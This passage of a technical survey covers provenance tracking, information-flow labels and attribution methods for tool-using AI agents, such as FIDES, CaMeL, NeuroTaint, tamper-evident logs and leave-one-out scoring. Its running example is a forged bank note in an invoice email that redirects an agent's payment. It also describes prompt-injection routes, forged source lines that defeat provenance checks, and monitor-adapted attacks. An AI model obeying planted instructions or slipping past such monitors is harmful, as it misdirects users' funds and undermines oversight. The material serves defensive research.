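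No one can predict which reading steps will matter, so it is safer to save the text from all of them and postpone the compute-intensive analysis until the agent proposes something that needs approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones, because large graphs are slow to query. In the Arden run, however, account C came in through a low-risk action, opening an email.

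### Choosing the level of detail

The record of an agent run can range from a one-line entry to a link for every phrase. Wang and colleagues distinguish six levels of detail in their survey of agent tracing.

| Level | What the approver can learn | Cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Which agent is acting, and for whom | One short record | Everything the agent read and did |
| Step | What happened in what order, and what the model received each time | A record per step, plus the stored text | Which parts of the text mattered |
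| Tool call | Which tool the agent wants to use, and which earlier results it had | Little more than a step record | Differences between the arguments of one call |
| Argument | Where the amount and the account number each came from | A source link for each argument, often an inferred one | Why the agent chose this tool, and whether the source is right |
| Claim | Whether a source supports a statement such as "C is the account on file" | Splitting text into claims and judging each one | Text that steered the agent without supporting any claim |
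| Text span | Which sentence or phrase a value came from | The most storage and analysis, and more for the approver to read | The overall course of the run, unless the screen also shows the steps |

For the Arden payment, a tool-call record would list one call, with 4,180 dollars and account C as its arguments, and three sources: the request, the invoice email and the supplier record. The approver can only judge the call as a whole. A rule requiring the supplier record as a source would allow the payment. A rule against any call with an outside email among its sources would block it, along with every correct payment whose amount came from an emailed invoice.

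An argument-level record has a separate line for each value:

- Amount: 4,180 dollars, from the invoice email
- Account: C, from the invoice email

The amount due and the account number both come from the same document. An invoice is the normal source for the amount, but the account number should have come from the supplier record, so an approver can accept the first line and question the second. A text-span link would also point to the note itself, so the approver wouldn't have to search the email for it.

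Only five of the 27 entries in the survey's table of representative systems record provenance at the level of arguments, and four of those are security tools. Wang and colleagues recommend argument-level provenance for agents that use tools, but they also advise logging at the level of steps. Both are possible if the step log includes the full text, because software can then search it for the source of each argument when an action needs approval. An account number is easy to find this way, but a paraphrase or a calculated total may match nothing in the log.

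### Trust in the record

Anyone with the right access can edit an ordinary log file, and that could include the AI agent if it can run commands on the same machine. Shah and Kathrotia's harness therefore writes to a separate store that the agent cannot change. That may be enough for an approver who trusts the company's staff and systems, but an outside auditor, or a supplier disputing a payment, has more reason to worry that the company has altered the log.

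A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries detectable. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores eight kinds of information about each action: what the model proposed, which automatic checks it passed, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent consulted, which code versions it used and which other agent delegated the task. The approval field includes the prompt the approver saw, so an investigator could later check whether the screen showed where account C came from.

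Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. An insider could recompute all the later hashes, though, so the system regularly places a fingerprint of the log where the company can't alter it. It groups the entries into batches, for example of 100, hashes them in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, M, remains. It combines this with the previous batch's fingerprint:

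Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, t is the batch number and ‖ joins two values end to end. The system publishes R, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a verifier check one entry out of 100 with about seven other hashes, without the other 99 entries. In tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

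Bindschaedler and colleagues' system guarantees that nobody has altered the recorded events, but not that every event reached the recorder. An attacker who takes over the machine can also write false entries from then on. The system leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it. For many agents, though, earlier reasoning is part of the context for the next step, so the log would lack the exact input that a replay needs.

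*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard "Minimal Explanation Packet" for audits, which includes tool inputs and outputs, a summary of the plan, and hashes of the evidence. A hash can confirm that an email has not changed, but hashes alone are of little use to an approver, who needs to read the email.

An attested log would also include proof of which program wrote it. This relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of the program's code. The hardware later signs a statement containing this hash and a hash of the program's input and output. Anyone with the published code can compute the expected hash and check the signature.

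Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a specific safety filter. Running in the protected area made the filters and the replies 25% to 38% slower, and each signed statement took another 98 milliseconds. The same method could prove that known, unmodified recording software had produced a log. But a valid proof shows only that the program ran, not how well it worked, and one of the filters they tested caught just 54% of unsafe content.

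Wang and colleagues found no reports of tamper-evident or attested traces in the systems they reviewed, including PROV-AGENT. *Agent Flight Recorder* appeared after their survey, but Shah and Kathrotia note that it does not cover summaries of the context or the state of the model server. According to *AI Identity*, no single standard for audit logs is widely used yet.

None of these protections helps if the harness accepts false provenance. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The forger of the Arden note could try the same thing by adding "Source: supplier record" below the account number. The remedy in that study was to link each result to the tool call that requested it and ignore any claim in the result's text about its source.

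## Following data through steps the system cannot see inside

Even a complete record of the Arden run shows only what went into the model and what came out, not which input led to which part of the output. Software can still mark the output with its possible sources. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), a paper on programs that call language models, points out that without knowledge of the call, software can only pass on the marks of every input or pass on none. Passing on none would hide the forged note as a possible source, so security tools usually pass on all of them.

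### Conservative propagation

A label is a tag that records something about a piece of data, such as which document it came from, who could have written it or who may read it. Under conservative propagation, a step's output inherits the labels of every input the step could have used.

How labels combine depends on what they record. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. If each label lists the people who could have written a document, the combined label is the union. When A, B or C could have written one document and B, C or D could have written another, text based on both gets the label {A, B, C, D}. If each label lists the people who may read a document, the combined label is the intersection. When A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text based on both. The simplest scheme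 has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and one untrusted input makes the output untrusted.

For provenance, a label can be a set of sources, and labels combine by union. The table shows how these labels carry through the Arden run, leaving out the system message and tool definitions. It uses Costa and colleagues' rule that a tool's result inherits the labels of the tool call, its arguments and the data the tool read.

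| Step | Output | Label of the output |
|---|---|---|
| User writes | Request to pay the March invoice | {request} |
| Model call 1 | Call to open the email | {request} |
| Email tool | Invoice email | {request, email} |
| Model call 2 | Call to look up Arden | {request, email} |
| Supplier lookup | Supplier record | {request, email, record} |
| Model call 3 | Amount: 4,180 dollars | {request, email, record} |
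| Model call 3 | Account: C | {request, email, record} |

The amount and the account have the same label, a list of everything the agent read. The label would have been the same if the agent had proposed account B, so the approver can't use it to tell the right payment from the wrong one.

With trusted and untrusted labels, everything after the email becomes untrusted, even the supplier record, which the company maintains itself. The agent chose which record to look up after reading the email, so a forged note could have pointed it to the wrong supplier.

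### What the labels can rule out

The rule misses no recorded input because it never drops a label. Each output carries the labels of its inputs, which carry the labels of their own inputs, and so on back to the start of the run. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, write this as

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here z′ is a new file, z₁ to zₖ are the inputs to the step that wrote it, and L is the recorded ancestry of each. The symbol ⊇ means that the ancestry on the left includes everything on the right, even if the step copied nothing from some of the inputs.

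Such a set may be too large but not too small. If a payment's label doesn't include the email, the email did not influence the payment by any recorded route, but an email that is included may not have mattered. Policies based on these labels therefore have the same limits as policies based on a tool-call record. A company can forbid payments that depend on an outside email, but it can't check that the account number came from the supplier record.

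Conservative propagation helps when the agent copies account C into the supplier table and then runs an ordinary query. The edited row inherits the email's label, and so does any later payment that uses the row, as long as the label is preserved in storage. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for AI agents that keeps labels on files between sessions, but each file has only one label. If the supplier table were such a file, one edit made after reading an email would mark every supplier's account as possibly derived from that email. Payments to Bexley would then carry the same warning as payments to Arden.

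The guarantee also depends on the record having no missing links. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that links each model message to every message in the history the model received. They point out that an unnecessary link can only make the monitor stricter, whereas a missing link hides part of the run from it.

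Data can influence an action without being passed to it. For example, a program might pay an invoice only if an email contains the word "urgent". The email then determines whether the payment happens, even though it supplies neither the amount nor the account. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that handles this by adding the condition's label to every action inside the branch. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls might still infer something about the secret data it read. They consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because under it the agent could hardly do anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

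### What over-labelling costs

Each model call reads the conversation so far, so labels accumulate as a run continues. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the established term "label creep" for this.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks that hide instructions in the data. They gave an ordinary GPT-4o agent one label for its whole context and blocked tool calls that broke a security policy. A typical policy forbade consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text. Even without an attack, the completion rate fell from 75.0% to 37.0% on office tasks, from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack. It did not fall on travel tasks, because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent had read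 untrusted text.

A system can also send flagged actions to a person instead of blocking them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with label tracking made 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approval requests than a basic agent without it, while completing as many tasks. Even coarse labels can help a system decide when to ask a person, but they are less useful for deciding what to show that person. The payment to account C would rightly reach the approver, but a payment to account B would arrive with the same flag.

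### Hiding text from the planner

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, narrows the labels by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The context keeps its trusted label, and each variable has its own label.

The planner can still use a variable without reading it. It can pass the variable's name to a tool, and FIDES fills in the content when the call runs. It can also send a question about the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined labels of all the inputs to that model.

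For the Arden payment, the planner would open the email but see only a name in place of the text. It would look up the supplier record, whose label stays trusted because no untrusted text has reached the planner, and read account B there. It would then ask the isolated model for the invoice total and propose a payment with two different labels:

- Amount: the variable that holds the total, untrusted, from the email
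- Account: B, trusted, from the supplier record

A policy could accept an untrusted amount but require a trusted account. If the planner had instead asked the isolated model for Arden's account number, the answer would have been untrusted and the policy would have stopped the payment. A forged invoice could still inflate the amount, because the isolated model reads the whole email.

Sometimes the planner must know what a hidden text contains before it can choose the next step. It can reveal the variable that holds the text, but this makes the context untrusted. FIDES can instead restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no, or picking from a fixed list. A policy can let the planner act on such a limited answer because it leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

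With policy checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four AgentDojo settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. No attack that broke the policies succeeded. FIDES failed some tasks because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or didn't use the isolated model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But many banking tasks fail whichever model is used, because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

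A "trusted" label doesn't show that an action is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the subject lines, which an outsider could have written. The planner flagged a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password without access to the subject line. The action complied with the policy because the planner had used only trusted data, but it was partly a guess, and an approver could not have learned that from the label alone.

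### Writing the plan as code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a program in place of the usual loop. One model reads the user's request and writes code before the agent opens any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the code and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. For Arden, the code might look like this:

```
email  = find_email("Arden March invoice")
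total  = ask_isolated_model("What is the invoice total?", email)
record = get_supplier("Arden")
pay(amount=total, account=record.account)
```

People can read this program and software can trace it, as with the SQL query that joined the invoice and supplier tables. The amount comes from the request and the email, and the account comes from the request and the supplier record. Account C can't reach the payment, whatever the note contains. Only the second line is opaque. A model extracts the total there, so the total inherits the label of the whole email.

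However, the code must anticipate what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares the programs that CaMeL writes for AgentDojo with those that an adapted version writes for operating a computer through its screen. The AgentDojo programs average 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches, which an approver could reasonably check. The computer-use programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and 24 of those branches depend on a model's answer. Few approvers would read that much code before each task, and the model-dependent branches again raise the question of which inputs influenced the decision.

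*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks. The completion rate can be much lower where tasks depend on untrusted content. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 7 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies on, and a similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on. Separating the planner from the executor may not be essential, though. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents a system that runs an ordinary agent loop and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL.

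### Regenerating the answer from fewer inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues leave the agent's design alone and try to justify a less restrictive label afterwards. Their system first runs the model on the full context and keeps the answer. It then removes all the untrusted documents at once and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer from what remains. The untrusted documents count as unnecessary if

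U(full context) − U(reduced context) ≤ λ

U measures how well the model predicts the answer. It is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. λ is the largest loss in U that the designer will tolerate. If the loss is no greater than λ, the system runs the model again on the reduced context, returns the new answer with the trusted label, and discards the old one.

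The second run makes the label reliable. Even if an attacker tricks the test into treating an influential document as unnecessary, the model writes the final answer without reading that document. The label is therefore still true, though the answer may be worse. In an experiment on news articles with a small Llama 2 model, 23% of the labels that the system relaxed left out an article that the original answer needed.

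For the Arden payment, the reduced context would contain the request and the supplier record, if the system treats the record as trusted. The model would be very unlikely to produce account C from these, so the payment would keep its untrusted label. But a payment to account B would also keep that label, because the amount appears only in the email. Testing each argument separately would distinguish the two accounts, since the model could regenerate B without the email but not C.

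Siddiqui and colleagues tested the system on 40 conversations they wrote, in which an assistant used search tools. In 20 of them, the trusted documents were enough to answer the question. The system found a trusted answer in 17 of these with the smaller Llama 2 model and 19 with the larger one, and the regenerated answers were as close to the reference answers as the originals were. In the other 20, answers written without the untrusted document scored about 0.3 lower on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The study did not measure completed tasks. The extra computation is modest with two labels, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the system from ever relaxing the label.

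Another option is to replace the yes-or-no label with a degree of influence. *GIF* (2026) describes a method that slightly alters the model's numerical representation of one passage and measures how much the probabilities of the output change. If they barely change, the passage carries little information into the output, so a policy could ignore it.

### Checking the arguments

Palumbo and colleagues keep FORGE's conservative links but add rules about individual actions and arguments. The rules check whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its target has an acceptable origin, so they can allow an action even after the agent has read untrusted text. For Arden, such a rule could allow a payment, because the user asked for one, but reject account C, because it is not the account in the supplier record.

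On AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent completed 62.5% of tasks under these rules when there was no attack. It completed 33.2% under FIDES's policy for whole contexts and 83.7% with neither. The agent did not hide text in variables, so the 33.2% is not a result for FIDES itself. Attacks succeeded in 0.9% of attempts under the argument rules, 0.6% under the whole-context policy and 14.1% with neither. In this test, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the argument rules as under the whole-context policy, with little loss of security, but somebody has to write the argument rules for each kind of action.

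The table collects the completion rates on AgentDojo without attacks.

| Method | What it tracks | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, Costa and colleagues | The whole context | 42% | 84% |
| FIDES with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues | Each variable | 50% | 61% |
| FORGE's argument rules, Palumbo and colleagues | Actions and arguments | 62.5% | 83.7% |
| CaMeL, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | Each value in a program | 77% | – |

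The figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different policies and agent setups. Hiding text from GPT-4o lowered the figure from 84% for the ordinary agent without checks to 61% for FIDES, before any policy blocked anything.

### Tracing paraphrases, decisions and memory

A tracker that works from the record alone, without changing how the agent runs, has to infer how data moved through the run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits a finished run for three ways untrusted data can reach a sensitive tool call.

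*Copied or paraphrased content.* NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the text that a tool returns and checks whether the code appears in a later tool call. If it doesn't, NeuroTaint looks for shared strings of characters, then for similar meaning, first in the document as a whole and then in short passages. The search for shared strings would find account C's number. The searches for similar meaning are meant to catch text that the model has reworded.

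A source can influence an agent's decision even when none of its content is copied. In one example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent then calls a different tool from the one it would normally use. If NeuroTaint finds no copied content, it replaces the suspect source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. The answer is a prediction, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

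*Reuse through memory.* An agent may store a document in one session and use it in another several days later. NeuroTaint saves the source label with the stored text and restores the label when the agent retrieves the text. It then runs the other two checks on the later tool call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from the source was supposed to influence the sensitive call. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the system finds:

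F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. It found all 75 cases in which the unique code, a shared string or a matching passage revealed the link, 75 of the 85 that depended on similarity of meaning, and 37 of the 40 that required the question about the agent's decision. Most of the false alarms came from scenarios in which the agent's output shared a topic with the untrusted source but was not based on it.

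The comparison with FIDES is less informative than it looks. Flagging all 400 scenarios would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above FIDES's score. Full conservative propagation should also miss no recorded source, yet FIDES missed 92 cases. Forty of these came from four frameworks in which it raised no alerts, which suggests that the test setup didn't capture the flows there. FIDES is also designed to block actions during a run, not to identify which source mattered. On two older benchmarks that other researchers built for detecting unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same.

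NeuroTaint's recall also fell from 0.935 to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios instead of the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The stronger model often ignored the planted instructions, so in many runs there was nothing to find, but the scoring still counted those runs as misses. The lower figure therefore does not reliably measure how well the tracker works with capable agents.

NeuroTaint runs its audit after the agent has acted, which is too late for an approver. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so it might be fast enough to run before an approval prompt, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

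### Following files through a workflow

Hossain and colleagues built their tracker to supply evidence for the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen they also tested with 80 people. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A forged instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it later asks to send. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

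The Ledger's monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, without relying on the agent's description of them. It keeps a graph of which files derive from which others, where the agent copied them and who gained access to them. When an operation writes a file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything the operation read. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the expected result with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is too incomplete to judge, "unknown".

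Conservative ancestry suits this example because the restriction is about what must not be in the file. Arden's restriction, "to the account on file", is harder to check because it requires the agent to use a particular source. The ancestry of the payment to account C includes the supplier record, so the monitor would also have to compare the account numbers.

The system test used scripted runs with 120 points where the next action would break the user's restriction. The monitor caught 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 matching points where the action was legitimate, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The points came from 24 templates with five variants each, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

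The monitor detected 95.0% of the violations visible in the proposed action itself and 86.2% of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues then removed or weakened parts of the monitor and measured recall on those 80 again.

| Change to the monitor or test | Violations caught, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 (86.2%) |
| No lineage links between files | 48 (60.0%) |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) |
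| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 (37.5%) |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 (75.0%) |
| Partial records | 51 (63.8%) |

Lineage links accounted for 21 of the 69 detections, but the user's restriction mattered more. Without it, the monitor could only warn about sensitive actions in general, so it caught fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

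Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no extra model calls. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions automatically in runs by two small open-weight models. For one model, unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and completed tasks fell from 104 to 100 in 120 ordinary runs. The other model's results were similar.

These figures are for a monitor with full records of what the agent does. With partial records, the monitor missed more violations and blocked more legitimate work, because the system treated "unknown" as a reason to refuse. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.3% with full records to 76.7% with partial ones. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person instead and telling them which evidence is missing.

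## Measuring which inputs changed a proposed action

Conservative labels list every input that could have affected the Arden payment, but they don't show which ones did. To find out which did, someone has to change the agent's context and check whether the proposed action changes.

### Leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out does this for one input at a time. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define the score of input X for action Y as

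Δ(X) = log P(Y | context) − log P(Y | context without X)

P is the probability that the model gives to the action. Software can compute it by attaching the finished tool call to the reduced context, reading off the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, and multiplying these probabilities. The model does not have to propose the payment again.

The table works this out for the payment of 4,180 dollars to account C, using natural logarithms. The probabilities are invented.

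| Context | Probability of the payment | Score of the removed input |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | – |
| Without the bank note | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| Without the user's request | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Without the supplier record | 0.93 | −0.03 |

Each score converts back into a ratio. The note made the payment 45 times as likely (0.90 / 0.02), and the request made it three times as likely. The supplier record has a slightly negative score because the agent would have been a little more likely to choose account C without it.

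A screen that sorted the inputs by score would put the supplier record last, although the approver most needs to see it. But the formula works for any candidate action, so software could also score the inputs for a payment to account B, which the agent did not propose. The supplier record would probably have a large positive score for that payment. Showing both sets of scores would alert the approver that two inputs support paying different accounts.

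Scores for single arguments are often clearer than a score for the whole call. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the score of a tool call splits exactly into one part for the choice of tool and one for each argument. Removing the note should barely affect the tool or the amount, so nearly all of the 3.81 comes from the account argument. Removing the whole email would also remove the invoice total, and the score for the call would then mix the effect of losing the note with the effect of losing the total.

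### Two copies of the same note

In another invented example, the forger sends the bank details in two emails and the agent reads both. Removing either email lowers the probability of the payment only from 0.90 to 0.89, but removing both lowers it to 0.02. Each email's leave-one-out score is log(0.90 / 0.89), or about 0.01. These scores imply that neither email mattered, although together they are the reason the agent chose account C.

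The responsibility measure from database research avoids this problem by allowing other rows to be removed first. Shapley values avoid it by averaging. Imagine adding the inputs to the context one at a time, and noting how much each addition raises the log probability of the action. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. With the rest of the context in place, each copy of the note can come first or second:

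- Added first, it contributes log(0.89 / 0.02) = 3.80.
- Added second, it contributes log(0.90 / 0.89) = 0.01.

The average is 1.90. The two copies' values add up to 3.81, the full effect of removing both.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is as impractical for long contexts as a complete search for witnesses, because both require testing every subset of the inputs. A value of 1.90 could also mislead an approver into thinking that deleting one email would remove half the problem, when it would change almost nothing. It would be clearer to say that the agent still chooses account C if either email is deleted, but not if both are.

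Even without a second email, the agent may make a copy itself by writing "pay the new account, C" in its reasoning. That sentence stays in the context when software removes the email. Kim and colleagues encountered this problem when they removed planted instructions from tool results and let the agent choose again. Attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time when the agent's earlier reasoning stayed in place, and 0.29% of the time when a placeholder replaced that reasoning. Tracing such a chain requires replaying earlier steps, not just the last one.

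### Estimating influence with fewer passes

Testing every sentence of a long context separately is slow. ContextCite, a method from 2024, instead removes many sentences at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the general procedure:

1. Remove a random selection of the inputs, keeping each with probability 1/2.
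2. Calculate how likely the model is to write the original output from what remains.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 to 256 times.
4. Find the weights w₁, w₂ and so on for which the sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … best predicts the results, where v is 1 for an input that was present and 0 for one that was not.

The weights are the influence scores. Researchers call the formula a surrogate because it stands in for the model. ContextCite's surrogate is sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero.

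This procedure can detect duplicated causes because a quarter of the random selections leave out both copies of the note. If only the two copies varied and the formula predicted log probabilities, the best weight for each would be 1.90, the same as its Shapley value. However, because the formula adds the weights, it cannot represent that one copy is enough.

ContextCite's scores predict the effects of removal well. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite with three open-weight models on two sets of questions and one set of news articles to summarize. They compared the predicted and actual effects of random removals using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect score. The average correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

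The drawback of ContextCite is that every new output needs a new set of random removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, does this work once in advance. It uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are more informative about influence than others. AT2 learns a coefficient for each head:

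score of an input = Σ (coefficient of head × attention from head to input)

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, which took about as much computation as 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new output then took less than half the time of one pass. AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from a surrogate built with many removals for that output. Simply averaging attention across all heads gave poor results for one of the models. AT2 also worked when the training examples came from a general dataset, so a company might not need to collect examples of its own payments.

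In the tests, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions, summarized articles and solved reasoning problems. None of the tasks involved tool calls.

### The sketching algorithm

Neither ContextCite nor AT2 guarantees how close its scores are to the true leave-one-out values. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm with such a guarantee, provided the model meets a condition called stability.

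The algorithm treats the removal of each token as a continuous variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed). The quantity of interest, such as the log probability of a tool call, is then a function of n variables, one for each token. Near the full context, this function has a Taylor series whose linear terms give the effect of changing each variable separately by a small amount. The higher-order terms describe curvature and interactions between tokens.

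One backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives all the linear terms exactly. There are too many higher terms to calculate one by one, since a prompt of 10,000 tokens has 100 million entries at the second order alone. Instead, the algorithm moves all the dials together in a random direction and calculates how the linear terms change. It repeats this in several directions and combines the results into an estimate for each token. Finally, it directly tests the few tokens with the least certain estimates.

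Stability means that the higher terms shrink quickly:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

T⁽ʳ⁾ is the collection of all terms of order r, the bars measure its overall size, and α is a function that limits how strong the terms can be. For a stable model, the number of evaluations needed for an error of about ε is proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This expression does not include the length of the prompt. For an error of 0.01, it comes to about 215 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary pass because it includes the derivatives.

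The guarantee depends on the assumption. If inputs interact strongly, α can be large, and so can the permitted error. There is also no agreed way to partially remove a token, and some ways would break stability. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask attention to the token. They found that the terms shrank as expected in Llama-3.2-1B, and that the algorithm estimated leave-one-out values accurately on a small retrieval task. That model, with about a billion parameters, is much smaller than those that run most agents. Because the algorithm estimates leave-one-out values, it would also give each copy of the duplicated note a score near zero.

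### What access each method needs

An older shortcut uses only the gradient, which corresponds to the linear terms. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a very small change in an input, but deleting a bank note is not a small change. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, AT2 was consistently more accurate than a gradient method and took about an eighth as long as one backward pass.

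Researchers can also study a model's circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a specific task. Wu and others, cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, identified "retrieval heads" that copy information from the context. Finding such a head active on the note would be good evidence that the digits of account C came from there, but it would not explain why the model proposed account C rather than account B.

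| Method | Access to the model | Extra work for one proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a given tool call | One pass per input |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given output | Typically 32 passes or more |
| Gradient | Model weights | One backward pass |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than half a pass, after costly training |
| Sketching | Gradients and higher derivatives | Depends on the accuracy wanted, not the prompt's length |
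| Rerunning the step and comparing outputs | Outputs only | One or more full reruns |

A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can use any of these methods. A customer of a hosted model has fewer options because, as Kim and colleagues note, commercial services typically don't return the probability of text the customer supplies. The customer can rerun the step, or calculate the scores with a different model.

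### Inputs that are enough to produce the action

Leave-one-out tests whether an input was necessary. Another test checks whether a set of inputs is sufficient, meaning the model would produce the same action from those inputs alone. If there are two copies of the note, neither copy is necessary, but either one is sufficient together with the request and the invoice.

Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B cybersecurity questions with six passages each, and measured how much the passages improved its accuracy. The passage that ContextCite ranked highest was enough on its own for 57% of the improvement. But removing that passage lost only 7% of the improvement, since the other five could largely replace it.

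BLIP, a system built by Lin and colleagues, looks for a small set of sentences that is sufficient for a model to reproduce its answer. It divides the source text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It then gives the model the top block, the top two, and so on until the model returns the original answer. If this takes too many blocks, BLIP switches to a binary search. It then deletes sentences from the remaining text, one at a time or in growing batches, until it can't delete any single sentence without changing the answer. On five collections of documents, the final selection averaged between 2.8% and 11.3% of the text.

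BLIP guarantees that this selection reproduces the answer and is minimal, meaning that removing any one sentence loses the answer. There may still be a smaller selection. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the model gives the answer from the first sentence of a four-sentence text, from the first three together, or from all four. BLIP returns the first three, because removing any one of them loses the answer.

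The guarantee also depends on judging correctly whether two answers are equivalent. When the wording differs, BLIP uses a language model for this, and such models were right about 94% of the time in a separate test. For a payment, software could compare the tool, the amount and the account number instead.

Selected sentences can reproduce an answer without being good evidence for it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for a paper's publication year and might find the right year in the reference-list entry for a different paper. BLIP can therefore search for several separate selections, though it isn't guaranteed to find them all. This would also help with the Arden payment with two forged emails. A single selection would include only one of them, and an approver who dismissed that email might not know about the other.

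In a small user study, eight people rated BLIP's selections and passages chosen by similarity search. Across police reports, legal documents, research papers and financial documents, BLIP's selections averaged between 4.1 and 5 out of 5 for usefulness, while the similarity search passages averaged between 2.8 and 3.3. Participants said BLIP's selections contained the right amount of information in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 38% for similarity search. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show whether people caught more wrong answers.

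### Scoring a tool call before it runs

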